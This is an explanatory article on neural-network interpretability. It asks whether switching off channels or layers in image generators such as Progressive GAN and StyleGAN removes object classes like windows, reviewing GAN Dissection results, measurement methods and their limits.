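# Can switching off a few parts of an image generator remove an object class such as windows?

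## The question and the terms it uses

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, and often a text prompt, into a picture. In some generators, switching off a small group of internal parts makes one kind of object largely disappear from the output. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known demonstration in *GAN Dissection*. They switched off 20 of the 512 channels in one layer of a network that generates conference rooms, and most of the windows vanished. The same method worked less well on networks that generate other scenes, such as bedrooms.

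People often ask whether switching off a few layers can remove the windows. The 2018 result does not settle that, because Bau and colleagues left every layer running and switched off only a small share of the channels in one. The difference between a layer and a channel is easiest to see by following a picture through the network.

### From random numbers to a picture

The network in that experiment was a Progressive GAN, a design introduced in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017). Training a GAN, or generative adversarial network, involves two networks. The generator makes pictures, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real photographs. Each adjusts in response to the other, and engineers usually discard the discriminator when training ends. Nobody labels the windows in the training photographs,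 so any part of the generator that corresponds to windows is a by-product of imitating pictures that contain them.

The finished generator turns a list of 512 random numbers into a picture through a series of layers. Each layer computes something new from the previous layer's output and passes on the whole result. The version in a follow-up paper, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), has 15 convolutional layers. The first turns the random list into 512 grids of numbers, each four cells by four. After every second layer, the network doubles the width and height of the grids by copying each number into a two-by-two block. By the fourteenth layer there are 32 grids of 256 by 256 cells. The fifteenth combines them into three grids, which hold the red, green and blue values of the picture.

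Each of these grids is a feature map, and the part of the layer that produces it is a channel. Training fixes the channel's weights, but the channel produces a different feature map for each picture because the random numbers change.

The fourth layer, where Bau and colleagues did much of their work, has 512 channels. Each produces an eight-by-eight feature map, which makes 32,768 numbers in all, and each cell of a map corresponds roughly to a block of 32 by 32 pixels in the finished picture. To compute one cell, a channel multiplies a three-by-three neighbourhood in each of the 512 incoming maps by its 4,608 weights and adds up the products. High values on the left of a map might go with a window on the left of the picture, but the channel does not set pixels directly, because every channel in the fifth layer takes in all 512 maps from the fourth, and ten more layers follow.

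What a channel corresponds to depends on its layer. In a generator of living rooms, Bau and colleagues found that almost no first-layer channels matched a kind of object. Many channels in layers four to seven did, while from the tenth layer on the matches were mostly to materials, edges and colours. The *GAN Dissection* project page (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) lists some fourth-layer examples from a generator of churches: channel 365 matches trees, 43 domes, 14 grass and 276 towers.

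### Layers and channels

Switching off 20 channels in the fourth layer sets 1,280 of its 32,768 numbers to zero, just under 4 per cent. Switching off the whole layer would set them all to zero. The later layers of this network have no other input, so it would then produce the same picture from every list of random numbers, which would not count as removing the windows.

The GAN papers call a channel a "unit", and the project page calls it a "neuron". In other networks, a neuron is something smaller. A layer in those networks may also have a bypass that carries information around it, so switching off the layer does less damage. A headline about "switching off parts of the network" could refer to channels, these smaller neurons or whole layers.

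Some evidence from language models suggests that the size of the part matters a good deal. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the parts that five models relied on for each of six tasks, first using coarse parts (large pieces of a layer, a few hundred to about 1,200 per model) and then single neurons (hundreds of thousands per model). Removing the coarse parts found for a task hurt that task, but removing those found for a different task hurt it nearly as much. The gap was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one selection method and 5.4 with the other. Single neurons were much more specific to their task, but far less consistent across its examples. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 per cent of those that mattered in a typical example. Image generators may differ, but this result is a reason not to assume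 that a finding about channels also holds for layers, or the reverse.

### Generators that follow a prompt

Each of the 2018 networks produced one type of scene without a text prompt, and the user could not choose what the scene contained. Most current generators follow a written prompt and belong to two main families.

A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, guided by the prompt. In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran two such models with 28 steps each. The whole network runs at every step, so anyone who switches off a layer also has to choose at which steps to do it.

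Diffusion models differ in where the text prompt enters. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) explains that in older models, the prompt enters through cross-attention layers, which are separate from the parts that handle spatial arrangement and visual detail. This separation gives experimenters an obvious place to intervene. Many newer models process text and image together in the same layers, so methods that depend on the separation do not carry over well.

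An autoregressive generator builds a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. Some predict one small patch after another, while others predict the entire picture at a coarse scale and then add finer scales. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the coarse-to-fine kind in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, using ten scales for a 512-by-512 image. Early scales set the overall layout, and later ones add detail. Here too, a layer runs many times, so we need to specify the scale as well as the layer.

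Text prompts allow an experiment that was not possible with the 2018 networks. A researcher can leave a component running instead of switching it off, and give it a neutral prompt, a copy of the original with a generic word in place of the target. For example, Jiang and colleagues change "The Batman walking in a snowy forest" to "a person walking in a snowy forest". If Batman disappears when only a few components receive the altered prompt, those components were passing on the information that produced him.

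### Switching parts off and measuring the result

Ablation means forcing chosen components to zero, or to some other uninformative value, while the rest of the network runs as before, without retraining. Zero is the usual choice, but it is slightly arbitrary. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that zero has no special meaning inside a network, and they consider a component's average value a slightly more principled substitute. The Progressive GAN's channels can output negative numbers, so zero is not the bottom of their range, and forcing a channel to zero may give the later layers a combination of values that rarely occurred in training.

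A semantic class is a kind of object that people recognise, such as window, tree or chair. Measuring how much of a class an ablation removes can involve thousands of pictures, so experimenters use a segmentation network, a neural network that labels each pixel with a class. They generate a picture, count its window pixels, generate it again from the same random numbers with the components off, and compare the counts. Bau and colleagues also forced components on to see whether objects appeared. Their average causal effect is the average presence of the class with the components on minus its average presence with them off. They divide this difference by the usual presence of the class so that rare classes can be compared with common ones. Because the measure combines adding and removing, a high value does not guarantee that ablation removes much.

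Counting windows with a segmentation network is imperfect. The usual score for segmentation is the overlap between the labelled region and the true one, divided by the total area the two cover. The network in the 2020 follow-up by Bau and colleagues averaged 23.4 per cent on objects. That is a mean over hundreds of classes, so it does not give the accuracy for windows, but it is a reason not to read much into small changes in the count. In 2018 the team compared the network-based labels for channels with labels from human raters. Most agreed, and many of the mismatches were close, such as "curtain" where people had written "window". The segmentation network also made mistakes on distorted pictures from an older GAN, so an ablation that distorts the picture could lower the window count even if a person would still see windows.

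Pixel counts for one class leave out the rest of the picture. Two other measures are common there.

FID, or Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a large set of generated pictures with a large set of real ones. An image-recognition network converts every picture into a list of numbers, and each set then has a mean *m* and a covariance matrix *C*, which records how the numbers vary together. With subscripts for the two sets,

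FID = |*m*₁ − *m*₂|² + Tr(*C*₁ + *C*₂ − 2(*C*₁*C*₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and two sets with the same mean and covariance score zero. FID describes whole sets, so it cannot reveal whether the sofa in one particular picture stayed put. It can also penalise success: if the real photographs are full of windows, a generator that no longer makes any has moved away from them.

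The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits a text. CLIP is a network that converts both pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, and the score is the similarity between the two lists, usually on a scale where 100 would be a perfect match. Even good generators score far below 100. Jiang and colleagues tested an unmodified generator on everyday captions and got an FID of 29.32 and a CLIP score of 31.40. After an erasure method reduced its output to generic pictures, the FID was 170.73 and the CLIP score was 13.09. Both measures clearly show damage this severe, but subtler changes, such as a different lamp on the same table, may barely affect either one.

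### Three claims in one

"These channels control windows" can mean at least three things.

1. Ablating the channels reduces the number or size of windows.
2. Ablating them changes nothing else.
3. Windows are located there: these channels, and not others, produce windows or store what the network has learned about them.

A pixel count can establish the claim about reduction, but only for the scenes and the ablation tested. The claim that nothing else changes is never quite true literally, since something has to take the window's place. When Bau and colleagues removed trees from pictures of churches, walls appeared in their place. A sensible version of the claim allows for this filling and is only about off-target changes, meaning changes to parts of the picture outside the class. The localisation claim is much stronger, and a successful ablation does not establish it.

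Switching off a component can remove windows even if that component doesn't represent windows. A toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda illustrates this. It has three components, A, B and C, and C is active only when A and B both are. Suppose A marks where the picture has an outer wall, B marks where daylight comes in, and C produces a window wherever the two coincide. Setting A to zero removes every window, but only because C needs the wall that A marks. An experimenter who tested only A might conclude that it was the window component, and one who tested only B would have equal reason to conclude the same about B.

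Zeroing a part can also hide its effect. If C produces a window when either A or B is active, zeroing A alone changes nothing, because B is enough. A would look irrelevant even though it can cause a window on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real language models contain backup components like this, which take over when the usual ones fail.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip from an early games console and removed its transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped one game from starting but left the other two running. The chip's design is fully known, and these transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which that game happened to need in a way that the others did not. Someone reasoning from the ablations alone would wrongly conclude that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors".

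The same caution appears in recent work on language models. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, grant that an ablation shows its own effect on the prompts tested, but "not yet a unique localisation". Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, similarly argues that showing that a model needs a component for a task does not explain why. Finding the reason takes further tests, such as moving the component's activity into a different context.

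In a generator of kitchen images, Bau and colleagues found that channel 314 in the fifth layer tends to be active when the picture has a large window. A simple threshold on its activity correctly predicted whether there would be one 78.2 per cent of the time. But the generator often produced large windows when the channel's activity was low, and they suggest that other channels may be able to produce windows too. This is a small piece of evidence against the idea that a single channel controls windows. Because the observation covers only one channel and involved no ablation, it cannot rule out that a larger group of channels produces all the windows.

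## Switching off channels in a GAN to remove windows

The fourth layer of a Progressive GAN has 512 channels, and there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 of them, which is too many to test. Much of the method that Bau and colleagues published in 2018 is therefore a search for a good set of 20. They first looked for channels whose activity lines up with an object in the finished picture. Then they forced channels off and on to find out which ones the object depends on.

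### Matching channels to objects

A fourth-layer feature map has only eight by eight cells, so Bau and colleagues enlarge it to the size of the picture and mark every pixel where its value exceeds a threshold. Call the marked pixels *A*. The segmentation network marks the pixels that it labels as a given class, such as window. Call those *B*. The match between the channel and the class is their intersection over union,

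IoU = E|*A* ∩ *B*| / E|*A* ∪ *B*|,

where |·| is a number of pixels and E is an average over many generated pictures. A channel that was active on exactly the window pixels would score 1, and one that was never active on a window would score 0. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a channel is typically active on 10,000 pixels, windows cover 6,000, and the two areas share 4,000. Together they cover 12,000 pixels, so the score is 0.33.

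The score depends on the threshold, because a low threshold marks most of the picture and a high one marks almost nothing. For each pairing of a channel with a class, Bau and colleagues use a separate set of pictures to find the threshold that maximises

I(*A*; *B*) / H(*A*, *B*).

The top of this fraction is the mutual information, which measures how much you learn about whether a pixel is in *B* from knowing whether it is in *A*. The bottom is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about both. The ratio is therefore the share of the uncertainty that the two masks have in common.

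Actual scores are modest. One dining-room channel scored 0.34 for tables, and one living-room channel scored 0.29 for sofas. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same work, reports 0.26 for the best window channel in a bedroom generator. An eight-by-eight grid is too coarse to trace the edges of a window, which probably lowers the scores.

A channel needs a score of only 0.05 to count as a match, provided its mask also agrees with the segmentation on more than 75 per cent of pixels. Two unrelated patches of 6,000 pixels, placed at random on a 256-by-256 picture, would share about 550 pixels on average and score just under 0.05. Human raters accepted most of the labels they checked, so the typical match is better than chance overlap, but any count of "window channels" is approximate.

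Many channels can match a single object class. In the dining-room generator, 31 of the 512 channels in the third layer matched tables or parts of tables. In the living-room generator, 65 of the 512 channels in the fourth layer matched sofas, so switching off 20 of them would leave 45 on.

### Forcing channels off and on

A channel can match windows without helping to produce them. It might affect the curtains on either side, for example. To test for an effect, Bau and colleagues divide the generator in two at the chosen layer. The early part turns the random numbers into the layer's output, *r*, and the late part, *f*, turns *r* into a picture. For a set of channels *U*, they run *f* with two altered inputs:

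*x*₀ = *f*(0, the rest of *r*), with the channels in *U* off;

*x*₁ = *f*(*k*, the rest of *r*), with the channels in *U* on.

The constant *k* is specific to the class. For each channel, it is the average value at places where the class appears, with more weight on the cells that the class covers more fully. In symbols, the average causal effect of *U* on the class is

ACE = (E[*s*(*x*₁)] − E[*s*(*x*₀)]) / E[*s*(*x*)],

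where *s* is the share of pixels that the segmentation network assigns to the class and *x* is the unaltered picture.

A set of channels can score well on this measure by adding many windows when forced on, even if forcing it off removes few. In an invented example, the usual window area is 1. Forcing one set on raises the area to 1.5 and forcing it off lowers it to 0.2, so its average causal effect is 1.3. Another set raises the area to 2.4 and lowers it only to 0.9. Its effect is higher, at 1.5, although forcing it off removes just a tenth of the window area. In the charts of their ablation results, Bau and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the portion of the class's pixels that disappears.

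To search for a good set, they replace the choice between "in the set" and "not in the set" with a weight. Every channel gets a number α between 0 and 1. In the "off" picture, the channel's output becomes (1 − α)*r*. In the "on" picture, it becomes α*k* + (1 − α)*r*. A weight of 0 leaves the channel alone, a weight of 1 forces it completely, and anything in between is a partial intervention. The best weights are those that minimise

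−ACE(α) + λ‖α‖,

where ‖α‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and λ sets how much this penalty counts. Without the penalty, a channel with a negligible effect on windows could still end up with a large weight.

The search uses stochastic gradient descent. The computer generates a small batch of pictures, calculates how a slight change to each weight would alter the total, adjusts all the weights slightly to improve the total, and repeats with a new batch. It resets any weight below 0 to 0 and any weight above 1 to 1.

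During this search, each intervention applies to a single cell of the feature map. Bau and colleagues draw half of the cells from places where the class is already present and half from places where it is absent but would appear if all 512 channels took the value *k*. Random cells would provide little information about doors, for example, because most of a church picture is sky, grass or trees, where a door would never appear.

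Each channel's weight starts at its IoU for the class divided by the highest IoU of any channel. If the best window channel scores 0.26, a channel that scores 0.13 starts at 0.5. Searches of this kind can end near their starting point, so this one may favour channels whose maps look like windows over channels that also affect windows but whose maps look less like them.

At the end, Bau and colleagues switch off the 20 channels with the highest weights and leave the other 492 on. They fixed the number at 20 to compare classes and generators on an equal basis, so it is not an estimate of how many channels windows depend on.

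### What disappeared and what stayed

In the conference-room generator, the researchers searched separately for channels that affect people, curtains, windows, tables and chairs. For each class, they then generated 1,000 pictures, all with that class's 20 channels switched off across the whole feature map. Most of the pixels showing people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished.

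Next they tried removing windows from five generators, each trained on a different type of scene, and searched each generator separately for 20 window channels. Removal worked most cleanly in conference rooms. It was harder in churches, kitchens, living rooms and bedrooms, and bedroom windows were as difficult to remove as tables and chairs had been in conference rooms. In some scenes the windows only became smaller or fewer, and in others something that looked similar, such as a painting, replaced them.

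Bau and colleagues plot the sizes of these differences in bar charts, but give no percentages in the text for any of the five classes or the five scenes. Their written result for conference-room windows is no more precise than "most".

The best figure in the text is for trees. In the 2020 follow-up, Bau and colleagues ranked the fourth-layer channels of a church generator by their IoU for trees. As they switched off more channels, starting from the top of the ranking, the trees became fewer and smaller. Switching off 20 channels reduced tree pixels by 53.3 per cent across 10,000 pictures, leaving nearly half of the tree area.

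This ranking did not use the search for causal weights, so the figure does not measure how well the 2018 method would have done. The 2018 paper plots a tree curve for each way of choosing channels, and there too the effect grew as more channels were switched off. Still, 53.3 per cent is a smaller effect than the before-and-after pictures suggest, since the tree or window in them usually disappears completely.

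### Missing pixels and missing windows

A percentage of pixels can also mislead readers about how many pictures still contain a window. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator makes 100 pictures of conference rooms with 5,000 window pixels each, or 500,000 in total. After the ablation, 70 pictures have no window pixels and the other 30 have 100,000 in total. The ablation has removed 80% of the window pixels, but 30 of the 100 pictures still contain a window.

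The ablation has removed 80 per cent of the window pixels, yet 30 per cent of the pictures still have a window. Those windows would be obvious to someone looking through the pictures. They average about 3,333 pixels, which is two-thirds of their original size and just over 5 per cent of the picture. When Bau and colleagues tested kitchen channel 314, they counted a window as large if it covered more than 5 per cent of the picture.

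The same 80 per cent could come from a very different result. If every window shrank to 1,000 pixels, the total would again be 100,000, but all 100 pictures would still have a window. When all the windows start at the same size, the two cases follow from one small equation:

share of pixels left = share of pictures with a window × average relative size of those windows.

This is 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.2 when 30 windows survive and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 when they all survive but shrink. If the windows start at different sizes, the big ones count for more, so an ablation could reach 80 per cent by removing a few glass walls while leaving dozens of small windows untouched.

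The pixel share is reasonable for ranking channels because it captures partial effects. The share of pictures that still contain a window is more relevant to the claim that an ablation stops a generator from producing windows, as is the minimum size at which a window counts. Bau and colleagues mainly measured pixels in 2018. They also say that tables and chairs rarely disappeared completely, but they give no number for this.

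### Why would bedrooms keep their windows?

Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the scene largely requires it. They give the examples of chairs, which define a conference room, and windows, which building codes require in bedrooms. The GAN, they write, "seems to have caught on to that pattern". *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, Bau's 2021 thesis, repeats the suggestion in a chapter based on the paper but adds no test of it.

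The suggestion is plausible because training rewards a generator for pictures that pass as photographs. If nearly every bedroom photograph showed a window, the discriminator could easily spot a windowless bedroom as fake, and the generator might never learn to make a convincing one.

But building codes apply to rooms, and a training photograph of a room may not show its windows. This explanation depends on how often windows appear in the training photographs of each scene, and Bau and colleagues do not compare that with how hard the windows were to remove. They also test only five classes in one generator and one class in five generators. With so few cases, it is easy to come up with a reason for each result afterwards. A proper test would take many classes that differ in how common they are and check whether the common ones resist removal. If the explanation is right, walls and ceilings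 should be harder to remove than any class on the list.

Even if this explanation is right, it only covers why training might make windows hard to remove, not how the windows survive when 20 channels are set to zero. Spare channels, normalisation and the later layers could each contribute, and all of them are compatible with the authors' suggestion.

### Spare window channels

The simplest possibility is that the bedroom generator has more than 20 channels that can produce a window. Channel 314 in the kitchen generator gives some support to this, since it was often inactive in pictures with large windows. Bau and colleagues compared its activity in 800 pictures with a large window and 800 without one, and report a threshold with 78.2 per cent accuracy. If that figure refers to these 1,600 pictures, the threshold misclassified about 350 of them, compared with about 800 for guessing.

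Charts in *On the Units of GANs* allow a rough check across scenes. They list the classes that match at least one fourth-layer channel in each generator. They also list matches to half an object, because Bau and colleagues divided each class into top, bottom, left and right halves. A class with channels for its halves as well as for the whole object probably has more channels to spare. The table shows these lists beside the removal results.

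| Scene and class | Channel for the whole object? | Channels for halves | With 20 channels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference room: curtain | no | none | mostly gone |
| Conference room: window | yes | none | mostly gone |
| Conference room: person | yes | top, bottom | mostly gone |
| Conference room: chair | yes | bottom, left, right | smaller |
| Conference room: table | yes | all four | smaller |
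| Kitchen: window | yes | all four | harder to remove |
| Living room: window | yes | all four | harder to remove |
| Bedroom: window | yes | all four | as hard as conference-room tables |
| Church: window | yes | none | harder to remove |

This is mostly the pattern that spare channels would produce. The classes with three or four kinds of half-channel were all hard to remove, and most of the others were not. The exception is churches, where windows had no half-channels but were still harder to remove than in conference rooms.

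I would not put much weight on nine rows.

The threshold for a match is low, and large windows may be more likely to have half-channels simply because they cover more cells of the map. If so, the pattern reflects window size.

In the bedroom chart, window comes first among the whole objects, and the axis runs up to 24 channels. If the bars are ordered from most channels to fewest, as they appear to be, 24 channels match whole bedroom windows and others match window halves, so switching off 20 would leave some of these channels on. In the conference-room chart, window comes seventh.

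The search that chose the 20 channels favoured them for adding windows as well as for removing them, so a different 20 might have removed more. The obvious next step would be to switch off more and more window channels in the bedroom generator, well past 20, and record how many pictures still have a window. If the windows disappeared while the bedroom stayed recognisable, it would be wrong to say that the generator cannot make a bedroom without them.

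The 2020 follow-up includes a more thorough test of spare channels, but on a network that recognises scenes instead of generating them. That network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50 per cent. Switching off the four most important channels in its last convolutional layer lowered this to 64.0 per cent, and switching off the top 20 lowered it to 53.5 per cent. When Bau and colleagues instead kept those 20 and switched off the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7 per cent, so the other channels added little to the network's ability to recognise ski resorts.

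This test would be difficult to repeat in a generator, because a generator with 492 of its 512 channels off would probably not produce a room at all. A small set of channels can be nearly sufficient for recognising a scene, but that does not show whether bedroom windows also depend on a small set.

### Normalisation

Another explanation comes from a routine step inside the Progressive GAN. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences*, point to pixel normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each location so that their overall size stays about the same. If *a*ⱼ is the value of channel *j* at some location and the layer has *M* channels, the value after normalisation is

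*b*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ / √((1/*M*) Σ *a*ᵢ² + ε),

where the sum runs over all the channels and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

If some of the values fall to zero, the denominator shrinks and the remaining values grow. Suppose, as an invented example, that the silenced channels supplied half of the sum of squares at a window. Silencing them reduces the denominator to about 71 per cent of its old value and raises every remaining value by 41 per cent. If some of the remaining channels also promote windows, this increase partly undoes the ablation. At a location where the silenced channels supplied only 4 per cent of the sum, the increase would be about 2 per cent.

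To isolate this effect, Liu and colleagues recorded the normalisation factors before the ablation and held them at those values in layers four to thirteen while the channels were off. They also did the opposite, running the intact channels with the factors from the ablated picture. With the ordinary picture and the ordinary ablation, this makes four versions. Write *Y* for the picture, *u* and *u*′ for the channels before and after ablation, and β and β′ for the factors before and after. Their estimate of the effect of normalisation is

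[*Y*(β′, *u*′) − *Y*(β′, *u*)] − [*Y*(β, *u*′) − *Y*(β, *u*)].

In words, this is the change that the ablation makes under the new factors, minus the change that it makes under the old ones.

The experiments covered only conference rooms. Switching off the top 20 channels for ceiling lights removed the lights, but switching off the top 20 for chairs only made the chairs slightly smaller. Switching off the top 20 for paintings removed the paintings, but new doors and windows appeared. This is the reverse of the 2018 result in which paintings replaced windows.

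Liu and colleagues connect these results to how the causal effect is distributed across channels. For paintings and lights, a few channels have most of the effect. For chairs, the effect is spread over many channels, so on their account switching off 20 leaves many others that normalisation can amplify. When the remaining channels contribute more to a different object, that object appears instead.

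The formal part of the argument is weaker than they suggest. They describe their estimate as unbiased, but this assumes that the effects of normalisation and of everything else simply add up, which there is little reason to expect in a network with many nonlinear layers. Holding the factors at their old values also puts the later layers in a state that did not occur in training. Comparing frozen and unfrozen factors is still informative, but it does not cleanly measure the effect of one cause.

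They did not test bedroom windows either. The 2018 study compared three versions of the bedroom generator, only one of which used pixel normalisation, so a fairly direct test is possible. Bau and colleagues reported that adding pixel normalisation raised the number of channels matching a class by 19 per cent. If windows were just as hard to remove in the two versions without it, normalisation could not be the main reason they remain.

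### Adding doors to churches

The later layers also respond to what surrounds an altered cell, and the clearest evidence comes from adding objects. Bau and colleagues took the 20 channels with the most effect on doors in a church generator and forced them to a high value at one cell of the fourth layer. They repeated this at different places in different pictures, using the same channels and values each time.

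The results depended heavily on location. A door often appeared on a building, particularly where there was already a window or brickwork. Its size, angle and style suited the building, although the intervention specified none of these. Usually nothing happened in the sky or on a tree. The 2020 follow-up repeated the experiment at every cell in 10,000 pictures, with a slightly different choice of channels and values, and again found it nearly impossible to add a door to trees or sky.

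To find out where in the network the doors were lost, Bau and colleagues measured how much each later layer changed after the intervention. They divided each channel's change by its usual level of activity to make the layers comparable. The change grew through the network and peaked at the twelfth layer. By the fourteenth layer, it was larger when the altered cell was near a building than when it was near trees or sky. The intervention at the fourth layer was identical in both cases, so the difference must have arisen in later layers.

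The later layers may suppress the door partly because forcing 20 channels at one cell leaves the other 492 at that cell unchanged, along with all 512 at each neighbouring cell. In a patch of sky, nearly all of these unchanged channels still have values that go with sky, and each channel in the next layer adds up contributions from the whole neighbourhood. Bau and colleagues list how the later layers suppress the door among their open questions.

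In a small class project, *Analysis of GANs*, Gurnani and Wu tried the same thing with windows. They picked the ten channels most often active on windows in each of two generators and forced them on in ten pictures per scene. Something appeared in six of the ten conference rooms but only two of the ten churches. The additions to the conference rooms were often just a patch of bright light or a white panel, so some "window channels" may have more to do with brightness than with windows. This is weak evidence because they chose the channels by activity, without testing for a causal effect.

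Removing a window may meet the same kind of resistance as adding a door to the sky. With 20 channels off in a bedroom, the other 492 may still have values associated with a wall, curtains and daylight on the floor. Later layers that combine those values could fill the gap with a smaller window or something else that belongs on a wall, such as a painting. That would fit the results in the harder scenes, but it remains a conjecture for bedrooms because Bau and colleagues traced the effects of adding doors, not of removing windows.

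## Altering or removing a whole layer

The channel experiments switched off 20 channels in a layer and left the rest on. Switching off an entire layer of a Progressive GAN would certainly remove the windows, but only by removing the whole room.

### What a layer of zeros does

The reason follows from splitting the generator into an early part, *h*, and a late part, *f*, as Bau and colleagues did. For random numbers *z* and layer output *r*, the picture is

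*x* = *f*(*r*), where *r* = *h*(*z*).

Setting the whole of *r* to zero gives

*x*₀ = *f*(0) for every *z*.

The random numbers no longer affect the picture, so every list of them produces the same one. That picture is unlikely to show a room. When a layer receives only zeros, each of its channels has the same value in every cell, a constant set during training. The layers after it then also produce uniform maps, except near the edges, where a channel's three-by-three neighbourhood extends beyond the map. The middle of the picture would therefore be one flat colour.

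Replacing the layer's output *r* with its average does not help, because the picture is then *f*(average *r*), which is also the same for every *z*. In either case a segmentation network would probably find few or no window pixels, so either change could look like a perfect ablation if judged only by a window count.

The derivation works only if *r* is the late part's only input. In StyleGAN, a later GAN design, a first network turns *z* into a second list of numbers, *w*, and every convolutional layer receives its own version of *w*. The late part is therefore *f*(*r*, *w*). Zeroing *r* leaves *f*(0, *w*), so the pictures would lose whatever the earlier layers computed but would still differ from one another.

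Skip connections are another exception. In many networks, a layer does not replace what it receives but adds something to it:

output = input + *g*(input).

Removing such a layer usually means setting *g* to zero, so that the input passes through unchanged. For example, if the input is 5.0 and the layer adds 0.3, bypassing the layer changes its output from 5.3 to 5.0, while zeroing the output changes it to 0. Later layers can often still work after the smaller change. This is why a picture can survive the removal of a layer in one network but not in another.

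### Where channels match objects

Even if removing a whole layer is too destructive, objects might still depend on some layers more than others. In the living-room generator that Bau and colleagues examined, only layers four to seven had many channels that matched objects, and layers four to six had the widest variety of objects. The first layer had only two such channels, both of which tended to match the ceiling.

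Because *x* = *f*(*r*) holds at every layer of this network, the output of any layer, including the first and the tenth, determines whether the picture will have a window. Layers four to seven therefore can't be singled out as the ones that make windows. Depth affects whether a single channel lines up with the window. The count in the first layer may also be low because its maps have only four by four cells, each covering 64 by 64 pixels, which is too coarse to match most objects well.

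### Changing the code at some layers of StyleGAN

StyleGAN allows a less disruptive experiment, in which a researcher changes the code that some layers receive but keeps every layer running. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019) did this in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, using a 14-layer StyleGAN trained on a mixture of bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms.

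They first had to find which way to change the code. They sampled 500,000 codes, generated a picture from each, and scored the pictures with existing classifiers, for example on whether a picture looked like a living room or a bedroom. They then fitted a flat boundary between the codes of the 2,000 highest-scoring pictures and those of the 2,000 lowest-scoring ones. Moving a code in the direction *n*, at right angles to this boundary, should make its picture look more like a living room.

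A boundary by itself is weak evidence that the generator can vary a property. Yang, Shen and Zhou managed to fit one for "railroad" in a bedroom generator, and it sorted the codes with 72.3 per cent accuracy. They therefore shifted the codes, generated new pictures and scored them again:

Δ*s* = (1/*K*) Σ max(*F*(*G*(*z* + λ*n*)) − *F*(*G*(*z*)), 0).

Here *G* is the generator, *F* is the classifier's score, the step λ is 2, and the sum runs over *K* = 1,000 random codes. To compare layers, they shifted only the code going to particular layers.

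The formula is lenient because it counts any fall in the score as zero. If a shift raised the score by 0.2 in half of the pictures and lowered it by 0.2 in the other half, Δ*s* would be 0.1 even though the average change was zero. A shift that merely disturbed the pictures could therefore have a positive Δ*s*.

People's judgements provide a partial check. Yang, Shen and Zhou altered 500 pictures at the four groups of layers from the re-scoring, and asked 20 users per concept which group was most appropriate for the change. The table gives the share of users who chose each group.

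| Property | Layers 1–2 | Layers 3–6 | Layers 7–12 | Layers 13–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Objects | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Attributes, such as lighting | 0% | 5% | 85% | 5% |
| Colour scheme | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |

If each user gave one answer, 90 per cent is 18 of the 20 users. The group is small, but the pattern is clear. Layers three to six also overlap with the layers where Bau and colleagues found most of their object channels. The two studies used different networks and measured different things, which makes their agreement more informative.

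Shifting the code at the wrong layers can change something other than the intended attribute. When Yang, Shen and Zhou altered only the first two layers, the layout changed whether they shifted the code in the direction for layout, objects, lighting or colour. A shift towards a different type of room, for example, only moved the viewpoint. Shifting the code in the direction for indoor lighting at every layer changed the furniture as well as the lighting, but the same shift at layers 7 to 12 alone changed only the lighting.

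They found a similar division in BigGAN, a generator that receives the type of scene as a separate input. Attributes were easier to change in its last six layers than in its first six. The Progressive GAN does not allow this comparison because its code enters only at the first layer.

#### From sofas to beds

Yang, Shen and Zhou shifted 500 pictures of living rooms towards bedrooms and then towards dining rooms, and used a segmentation network to compare each pixel's label before and after. Sofas tended to become beds and pillows, and beds then became tables and chairs. Ceilings and floors mostly kept their labels, and in one example a lamp stayed where it was while the room around it changed.

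These results show that the code at layers three to six strongly influences which objects appear, but not that removing those layers would remove sofas. The same four layers ran throughout and produced the sofa, the bed that replaced it and then the dining table, with the direction of the shift determining which object appeared.

"Objects" also has a narrow meaning here. The boundary separated types of room, so users were judging changes such as a bedroom becoming a living room. One could instead fit a boundary between pictures with and without windows and shift the code at layers three to six. If the windows disappeared, the experiment would show how to make a working generator produce a windowless room, but it would not identify a component that the generator needs only for windows.

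### Skipping one block of a diffusion transformer

Researchers have removed whole layers from diffusion transformers, which are diffusion models built as a long chain of blocks. Each block updates numbers that represent patches of the picture, and in many recent models it also updates numbers that represent the words of the prompt. Papers use "block" and "layer" interchangeably here and number them from 0.

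The blocks have skip connections, so the state at the end of the chain is the state at the start plus everything the blocks have added:

final state = initial state + *g*₀ + *g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ.

Skipping a block deletes one term from this sum. It also changes the later terms a little, because the later blocks receive a slightly different input.

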